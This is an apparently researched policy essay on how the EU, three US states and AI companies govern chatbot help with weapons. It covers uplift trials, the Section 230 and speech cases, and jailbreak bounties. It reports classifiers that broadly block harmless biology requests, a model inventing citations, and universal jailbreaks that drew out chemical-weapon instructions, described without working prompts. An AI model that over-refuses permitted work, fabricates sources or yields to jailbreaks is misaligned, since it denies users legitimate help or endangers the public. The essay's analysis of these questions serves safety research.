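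The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and may express this in figures or with a label such as "moderate". It bases the estimate on tests of the model. The testers must be at least as good at getting answers out of the model as the people likely to misuse it. They also need enough time, and the Code says at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since they would learn little about what information a model could provide if it refused every question. The company can then compare the risk with and without its safeguards.

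Next, the company applies its acceptance criteria, the rules it has written for deciding how much risk it will tolerate. For the four mandatory risks, these are tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the current model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company must also allow for error, including the possibility that users will get around its safeguards. The Code's term for this allowance is "safety margin", which Anthropic uses in a different sense. If the risk is too high, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

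Measure 5.1, the passage most relevant to jailbreaks, calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Fine-tuning here means further training, which an attacker can use to remove a model's refusals. The measure's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring questions and answers, and giving early access only to vetted users. The company has to choose safeguards that suit how it releases the model. For example, it can't count on monitoring if it publishes the model's parameters.

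Under an appendix to the Code, the more the case for release depends on a particular safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it, including with jailbreaks. If our laboratory model is acceptable only because a classifier catches questions about toxins, the company needs strong evidence that the classifier keeps working when people try to evade it. One of the Code's recitals also encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value to medical research, and acknowledges that such methods take more technical effort than blunter safeguards.

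Finally, the company sets out its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must explain why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must also describe each safeguard's limitations, list the topics the model should refuse and include at least five random samples from every relevant evaluation. The company must update the report if events seriously undermine its reasoning, and normally every six months for its most capable models. It must keep detailed records for at least ten years. The public may see only a summary, without commercially sensitive details or information that would weaken the safeguards.

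These steps are demanding, but the Code gives no figure for "sufficiently robust", whereas China's standard sets pass marks. The European wording will date more slowly, because the Code repeatedly requires companies to use at least the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice. A safeguard that was adequate in 2025 may therefore be inadequate two years later. But a company cannot know in advance exactly what will satisfy the AI Office, and outsiders have no pass mark to check the company against.

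### The Commission's powers and first requests

Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An investigator therefore has to check when each model was released as well as who made it.

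Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them and order a provider to reduce a risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission adopted procedural rules for its evaluations on 20 July. According to Sorainen, another law firm, the rules cover access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model.

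The Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to its spokesman, Thomas Regnier. He was answering a journalist's question on 11 September about recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Providers can therefore face severe consequences under a process duty, even though it tolerates individual failures.

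The AI Office took a milder first formal step in late August, when it sent requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, reportedly confirmed that this set went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The reported topics all concern how companies manage risk, as one would expect under a process duty.

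A separate set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security, so Arab48 may have combined the two groups. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach, but companies can be fined for refusing to answer one, according to The Next Web.

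### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have adopted similar but lighter duties. California's SB 53 came first, New York's RAISE Act followed, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds.

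The main state duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that build the most advanced models and have high revenues. In Illinois, the audit requirement applies to those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Article 55 has no revenue test, so a small company with a very powerful model could be exempt from the main state duties but still subject to the European ones.

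Illinois requires each covered developer to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must also address cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that developers must review the framework every year and publish and justify any important change within 30 days.

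Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially changed model. In Illinois, the report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and general restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They can put all this in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a model.

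| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Published documents | Safety framework and transparency reports | Safety framework and transparency reports | Safety framework, transparency reports and audit summaries |
| Annual outside audit, as of July 2026 | No | No | Yes |
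| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Duty to block a particular output | No | No | No |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Wilson Sonsini gives the two Illinois dates. Illinois has also prepared for a possible federal law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a state agency can designate federal requirements at least as strict as the state's, and complying with those can then substitute for complying with some of the state requirements.

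The last row of the table shows the main difference from the outcome view. A Californian developer must say how it will deal with the risk that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, but SB 53 doesn't list answers that the model must withhold. SB 53 also focuses on catastrophic risks, which leaves out most of the advice about rifles and untraceable guns that worried the 21 prosecutors, so a state that wanted to stop such advice would need a different law.

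### How companies set their own thresholds

Companies were writing safety frameworks before any law required them. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards against misuse, but only nine set capability thresholds, and nine give conditions under which the company would stop a release.

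How much a framework demands depends on where the company sets the trigger for stronger safeguards. The versions that METR compared put the first CBRN trigger in slightly different places:

- **Anthropic** set it at a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them.
- **OpenAI** set it at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. Novices here have basic relevant training, and the comparison is with the tools available in 2021.
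- **Google DeepMind** set it at help for people with low to medium resources that would add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both compare a model with a world before today's chatbots, which keeps the standard from gradually weakening. If each company instead compared its new model with the best rival already on sale, every release might seem to add only a little danger, even as the total grew.

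None of these triggers is numerical. A company has to judge whether help is "significant" or "meaningful", and two companies testing the same model could reasonably disagree. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science of measuring these risks is still young. The xAI framework relies more on quantitative benchmarks, which METR notes is unusual, but it commits to them only weakly, describing them as thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize". A numerical threshold would make a broken promise easier to detect, but meeting it would be little evidence of safety if the benchmark were poor.

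The wording on safeguards is similarly open-ended. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. At the "Critical" level, which includes being able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, the company also needs safeguards while it is developing the model.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

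The change shows how fragile voluntary limits are when companies compete, which is one of the better arguments for putting them into law. A company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, but it loses far fewer if the law makes the rival stop too.

### When a company breaks its published framework

A company that broke a voluntary framework mostly risked embarrassment. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If a company promises a test in its framework and then skips it, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

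Illinois allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, notes that it gives private citizens no right to sue. Victims of an attack would still need an ordinary claim such as negligence, although they might use the framework the company broke as evidence of what it had considered reasonable.

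These penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that just passes the $500 million mark, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%. Breaking a framework is not a separate offence in the EU, but it weakens a company's argument that it has met its duties under Article 55. The Code also requires companies to record each failure to follow their framework and the reasons for it, and to draw up a plan to correct any failure that could recur.

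The American approach holds companies to their own promises, which makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. A developer that promises to block 99% of attempts in a specified test can clearly fail, while one that promises "appropriate" safeguards has room to argue that it complied. Publication reduces this problem to some extent, because journalists, customers and regulators can compare frameworks and criticise weak ones, but a company still faces no legal penalty for declining to make a strong promise.

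### The objection that providers grade themselves

Critics of process duties object more generally that the provider has a conflict of interest. It writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean, and it usually earns money only if it releases the model. Putting its reasons in writing doesn't remove that conflict. A company could fully document a decision like OpenAI's reported lowering of GPT-5's risk rating and still have made a bad one.

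Supporters of process duties mostly accept the criticism and answer that someone other than the company should check its work. Illinois has gone furthest among the three states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the state's audits as a move from asking companies to describe their precautions to asking them to show that they work. According to MS Law Group, auditors may have no financial interest in the developer and must check whether it is following its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are serious gaps. The company must publish a summary, and regulators receive a redacted report.

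An audit of this kind should catch a company that promised a jailbreak test and never ran it. It is less likely to catch one whose framework set the trigger too high, because the auditor's main task is to compare the company's conduct with its own document. How much the check for "gaps" adds will depend on how broadly auditors interpret it. The developer also hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has some reason to be lenient, even without owning shares in the company.

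The EU's Code also normally requires outside evaluators with expertise in the relevant risk to run their own tests on a model before its release. These evaluators must be independent of the provider in their finances and management. The provider must give them adequate time and access, including to a version with few safeguards where appropriate, and cannot store or analyse their test questions without permission. After release, it must give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable models and must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, subject to conditions.

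This answers the objection better than the Illinois audit does, because outside evaluators can discover a danger that the provider's framework overlooked. But the Code contains two exceptions. A provider need not use outside evaluators before release if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment. The provider makes the initial judgement about whether that is so. It also need not use them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few people specialise in both AI and biological weapons.

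The AI Office provides a further check because it can question a provider's reasoning and evaluate the model itself. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Its main difficulty is capacity. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget appeared inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Code's drafters had already called for a safety unit of 100. Without enough specialists, the office could have little means of judging whether the arguments in long, well-written Model Reports are sound.

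Groups that the companies did not choose can also test the public products, as CCDH did and FAR.AI does for its security leaderboard. They don't depend on fees from providers, but they usually cannot see a provider's internal results or test a model before release. American auditors will have some of that access, but the first audits under SB 315 are not due until 2028.

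## The view that the duty should cover only answers that add to the danger

People who favour a narrow duty argue that a provider should be responsible only for uplift, meaning help that a would-be attacker could not easily get elsewhere. They would not hold it responsible for repeating a chemistry textbook's description of poisons or a hunting guide's explanation of how a rifle works.

The lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people, show what this view would mean in practice. The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT told the accused man how certain guns worked, when the student union was busy and what kinds of mass shooting attract attention. Brown (2026), in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, calls this neutral information and points out that people ask such questions for innocent reasons,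 including hunting and academic research. OpenAI has told the court that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

The widow argues in her complaint that the conversations as a whole "would have led any thinking human" to see an imminent plan to hurt people (EIN Presswire's *Lawsuit* (2026)). Brown replies that the questions may have been spread over many sessions, among requests for help with homework and dating. An uplift test cannot settle this dispute, because an answer can add nothing to what the user could have looked up and still come after obvious signs of what he intends. A state that wanted chatbots to act on those signs would need a separate rule.

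California wrote a version of the narrow view into SB 53. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that runs a chatbot. A developer can therefore rely on this exclusion if a published paper gives the same information, but not if the only other source is a rival chatbot. It is harder to say whether the exclusion covers a workable plan that a chatbot puts together from facts in fifty papers, but it probably does not, because only the individual facts are public.

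### What a chatbot adds for a beginner

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of uplift for beginners, a randomised trial run in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

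On the study's main measure, four of the 77 participants with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Chatbots seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without. Participants with chatbots also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners needed to see how to do the work as well as read about it.

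This is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn a beginner into a competent virologist, but weaker evidence that chatbots added nothing. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

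The trial also can't settle the matter for later models. Participants struggled with one task partly because the chatbots often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could make fewer of these mistakes. People may also become better at using chatbots than the participants, who had four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

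However, higher test scores would not prove that newer models help beginners more. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test, yet most participants still failed. Only another laboratory trial could show whether newer models help more, and nobody appears to have published one with 2026 models.

### What a chatbot adds for people with training

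Developers' findings from 2026 are more worrying, but they mostly concern people who already know some science. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers the model's abilities without its usual safeguards. The company treats the model as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with a basic technical background. It concluded that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

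Anthropic's strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them experts in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with a specialist in using AI. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than all three expert teams, which suggests that the model made up for the generalists' missing knowledge. Each team took 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

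These results are striking but come from very few people. Every team had the model, so the graders could only estimate the time saved, not measure it against teams without the model. In a separate trial on chemical weapons, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported moderate uplift. In a biological trial, five teams said the model had helped them with most steps, but every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic did not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it does not know whether they would work.

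The findings support the main reply to the library argument, which is that a chatbot combines and corrects facts that are scattered across a library. Anthropic's reviewers praised the model's mastery of the literature and its ability to combine knowledge from different fields. Some said it gave integrated design help "few people could provide on demand". In chemistry, it could suggest corrections for known points of failure in a procedure. But it also invented citations and sometimes carried out plans despite having identified flaws in them, so users needed expertise to catch its mistakes.

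Uplift also rises with a model's capability. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model from the same month, would give only limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. Under a narrow duty, a provider would therefore have to extend its list of forbidden answers as models improve. It would also have to consider who might be asking, since an answer that is useless to a beginner could save a trained team weeks.

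### Harmless requests that classifiers block

A narrow duty is easier to defend by pointing to the drawbacks of blocking. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

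Anthropic retrained the classifier in August 2026 and reported that biology questions now triggered the switch about 85% less often. People could again get help from Fable 5 with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but it did not publish a catch rate that would let outsiders check. If the claim is true, most of the original blocking did little for safety.

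Fable 5 still blocks virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic says this makes it unusable for professional biology research and drug development, but argues that dangerous and useful work can look the same in these fields. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic's answer is to give verified scientists separate access. That should help an established laboratory, but could leave out a student or a small company without the right credentials.

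Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, compared both kinds of error across 26 models released in 2024 and 2025. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes 500 dangerous prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, each paired with a harmless version. In one pair, the dangerous prompt is a request for laboratory instructions for a nerve agent, and the harmless one is a request for laboratory instructions for aspirin. The risk score, out of 100, reflects how much dangerous detail the answers contained. In line with the narrow view, the scoring questions were meant to count only help beyond what is easy to find elsewhere.

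| Model | Parameters available to download | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| o1 | No | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 22.7 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 78.1 | 0.6% |

Models that refused more harmless prompts generally had lower risk scores, but the size of the trade-off varied considerably. OpenAI's o1 refused about a quarter as many harmless prompts as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its risk score was less than eight points higher. The models are now old and the test used only single messages, so the figures are better evidence of the trade-off than of how today's products behave.

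Even a very accurate classifier blocks many more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot receives 1 billion requests and that one in a million is dangerous, or 1,000 in total. If the classifier catches all 1,000 and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, it blocks about 1 million harmless requests, or 1,000 for each dangerous one. Reducing the error rate by 85% would cut this to about 150. But if only one dangerous request in ten would have produced an answer that added anything to public sources, the classifier would, at its original error rate, block about 10,000 harmless requests for each such answer it prevented.

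Whether a classifier blocks too many harmless requests depends on how much harm the blocking does and how much it prevents. Giving a thousand people a slightly worse answer may be justified if it stops one person from making a pathogen, but it is much harder to justify when the request is for a comparison of hunting rifles. The average block rate also doesn't show who is affected. A classifier that blocks 0.1% of all requests could still block most of what a virologist asks.

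### Attackers who can use another model

Supporters of a narrow duty also argue that strict rules for closed chatbots, which people can use only through the provider, achieve little if an attacker can download an open-weight model. Knight and colleagues' results give this argument some support. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, had the highest risk score of the models they tested. An attacker who could choose the most compliant model for each prompt would have reached a score of 89.0, however careful the makers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been. Llama 3.1 405B had a much lower risk score than DeepSeek R1, but anyone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing.

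The strength of this objection depends on how capable open-weight models are. FORTRESS measures what a model will write but doesn't test whether the instructions work. If the best closed model can help a trained team of attackers and the best open-weight model can't, blocking the closed model's answers still denies the team help. That benefit lasts only until an equally capable model can be downloaded, which may take only a few months, but governments and laboratories can use that time to prepare. The objection is strongest against blocking answers that many older models already give.

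### Section 230 and text that a chatbot writes

In the United States, a provider might avoid the question of uplift if section 230 protected it from suits over its chatbot's answers. Few people with influence over the law seem to think it does. Chris Cox, who co-wrote section 230 as a congressman, believes it doesn't protect AI output, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, as GZERO Media reports. Character.AI did not raise section 230 when a mother sued it over her son's suicide (Fortune (2025)).

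Courts have not settled the point, and the closest decisions concern platforms that apply AI to other people's content. Crowell & Moring describe a split within one federal court in California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court found that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, *Forrest* and *Bouck*, it found that the statute might not protect the use of AI to improve or rewrite advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that *Bouck* is an early ruling that doesn't bind other courts.

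When a chatbot quotes a web page, its provider can plausibly argue that someone else provided the information. That argument gets weaker as the chatbot selects, combines and corrects what it has learned, so the provider would have the least protection for the answers most likely to add to the danger.

### Free speech and instructions for crime

Providers have a better argument under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, makes it in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters sued the publisher of an encyclopedia after relying on it and becoming so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled against them, reasoning that product liability applies to physical things, such as a book's paper and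 binding, and not to the ideas inside. FIRE argues that the same should be true of a chatbot's words. It also warns that broad liability would lead providers to close off whole subjects, because they can't review every sentence in advance as a newspaper can.

Judges have not yet accepted that a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, hearing the suit against Character.AI, wrote that at that early stage of the case she was "not prepared to hold" that it was, Courthouse News reported. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to the Free Speech Center. The parties later settled. In a brief announced that August, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, stressed users' right to receive a chatbot's output and the human choices behind a model's words. EFF (2025) warned that without any constitutional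 protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticised it.

Protected speech can still lead to liability, and the most relevant precedent for dangerous outputs is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A hired killer murdered three people after studying *Hit Man*, a manual on contract killing, and the victims' relatives sued the publisher. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar their claim that the publisher had aided and abetted the murders. The court distinguished between arguing for crime in the abstract, which the Constitution largely protects, and giving detailed instructions for committing it.

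Working weapons instructions look more like *Hit Man* than like an inaccurate mushroom guide, because the information is accurate and the reader uses it against other people. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the court's decision, that it intended criminals to use the book. A chatbot provider is unlikely to concede that, and its efforts to train the model to refuse would be evidence against that intention.

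*Rice* also gives limited support to the view that the duty should depend on uplift. The court based its decision on the publisher's intention and the detail of its instructions, not on whether the killer could have learned the same methods elsewhere. In November 2026, OpenAI again asked the Florida court to dismiss the university shooting claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The fact that the information was public may help the company show that it did not mean to assist a crime, but under *Rice* it would not be a complete defence.

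## The view that jailbreak reports should stay confidential

People who favour confidentiality want anyone who finds a jailbreak to report it only to the provider and keep it secret even after the provider fixes it. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for reports of biological jailbreaks on roughly these terms.

The main reason for secrecy is that a working CBRN jailbreak is dangerous in itself, since it may be just text that people can copy and use without understanding why it works. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want the companies to loosen their NDAs, agree that posting a powerful jailbreak is unsafe until the provider has fixed the vulnerability. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that chatbots will help them troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

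The danger that attackers will use a jailbreak before it is fixed would, by itself, justify only an embargo. The case for secrecy after a fix is that repairs are often partial, so a published method could show attackers where to look for a variant that still works. A competitor's chatbot may also have the same weakness, and the competitor may need longer to repair it or may not know about it.

These arguments are strongest for a rare method that took great skill to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. If attackers can find another jailbreak that easily, keeping one confidential achieves little.

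Payment is also part of the case for confidentiality. Anthropic has argued that without a legitimate, well-paid channel, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. The payment probably matters more than the NDA, which binds only people who sign it and is unlikely to worry someone willing to deal with criminals. It is unclear whether the companies pay enough, since nobody seems to have published good evidence of what a criminal buyer would offer.

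Finally, the companies give participants sensitive material, including lists of harmful biology questions and, in some rounds, access to unreleased classifiers. A company has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but that doesn't explain why a finder should stay silent about the general nature of a flaw the company has fixed.

### The biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI ran its first biology bounty in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. It offered the same prizes for GPT-5 that September. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April 2026, reduced the test to five biology questions. One prompt had to get all five answered from a new chat without triggering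 moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned these occasional rounds into a continuous private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000.

Anthropic has raised its rewards too. An early version of its bounty offered up to $15,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for CBRN jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) currently offers up to $35,000. Participants get free access to a version of Anthropic's latest model with the same classifiers as the public version.

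| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | People whose applications OpenAI accepts | People whose applications Anthropic accepts |
| What counts as success | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's set biology challenge | A new universal jailbreak that draws detailed answers to Anthropic's set biology questions |
| Highest reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Partial success | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Sliding scale under an internal rubric |
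| What the NDA covers | All prompts, answers, findings and communications, under the GPT-5.5 terms | Jailbreaks, test questions, details of models and safeguards, and other participants' identities |
| Published end date for the NDA | None | None |

Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish whatever they submit. It could therefore publish a participant's discovery in a research paper while the participant still needed permission to discuss it.

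Both programmes now focus on biology. Someone who found a jailbreak that worked only for chemical or nuclear weapons would probably not qualify for either reward, although publishing it could be just as hazardous. Anthropic accepts reports of universal biological jailbreaks that people find on social media and other public forums, which helps it learn about methods that are no longer secret.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have said that the two companies' bounties could be a useful way to reduce the risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They compared the bounties to the disclosure programmes that make ordinary software more secure. Most of those programmes eventually let the finder publish, so the comparison supports paying for reports more than it supports keeping them confidential permanently.

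### Why other companies exclude jailbreaks

Many providers keep jailbreaks out of their vulnerability programmes altogether. In 2024, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explained why its own programme did so:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who enters it, which makes its impact hard to assess.
- Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to say whether two jailbreaks are the same one.
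- A model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, so a complete fix may not be feasible.

The point about sessions makes sense for ordinary security flaws, which matter mostly because they let one person harm another user. It is a poor reason to exclude weapons instructions, which endanger people outside the conversation. Jailbreaks are hard to compare, but one way to manage this is to set fixed questions and offer the main prize to the first person who gets them all answered, as OpenAI's bounty does.

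Google kept the exclusion in October 2025, when it launched a separate rewards programme for its AI products. The programme pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data, but nothing for a jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google said a rewards programme was the wrong format for problems with a model's content because they need long-term work across disciplines. It asked people to use the reporting tools inside its products instead.

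Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. They could label an answer as unsafe with a thumbs-down button, but they received no acknowledgement. A form for reporting illegal content included a warning that Google might not act on the report. Neither tool let them describe the method used to get the answer. Even if Google is right that a full repair takes years, its safety staff would benefit from knowing which methods work now.

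Unlike supporters of confidentiality, Google does not try to control what finders disclose about the flaws it does accept, though it asks for reasonable notice before publication. Google says, "We buy bugs, not silence." In 2024 it also said it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact.

OpenAI once gave a similar reason for turning jailbreaks away. In 2024 it said on its page on Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, that safety issues were unsuitable because they were not separate bugs it could fix directly. A year later it was paying for biological jailbreaks, so it evidently decided that reports were worth having even without a complete fix. The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March still excludes jailbreaks. The company specifically rules out those that only make a model rude or produce information easy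 to find with a search engine, which is close to the view that only uplift should count.

Meta limits its bounty to privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). The limit determines what Meta will pay for, but it isn't a reason to exclude weapons jailbreaks.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, asks people who find jailbreaks to email its safety team. Its separate bounty, which pays up to $20,000 for the worst security flaws, does not cover jailbreaks. The company promises on its website to "take every report seriously". In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the safety team about a universal jailbreak and enclosed redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. Staff may have fixed the flaw without writing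 back, but a finder who hears nothing can't know whether to warn anyone else.

Smaller companies' rules can be harder to interpret. Piao (2026) examined 264 AI vendors in *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* and found that some policies don't mention AI flaws, so a researcher cannot tell whether the company wants to hear about a jailbreak.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

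If people who find a jailbreak may tell only one company, someone else has to warn the others. The Frontier Model Forum has a private channel that could be used for this. In March 2025 all its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about severe risks, and the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists jailbreaks among the flaws they may share. The agreement also covers threats, such as attempts to steal a model, and newly discovered capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

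The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to test a model or improve a classifier. The Forum has set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. Google and Meta could therefore learn of a jailbreak from a competitor, even though their own bounties would not reward an outsider for reporting it.

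The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures through the channel. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on requests that could serve either harmful or legitimate purposes. It considers some of this material too sensitive to publish. Three months later, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* credited the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

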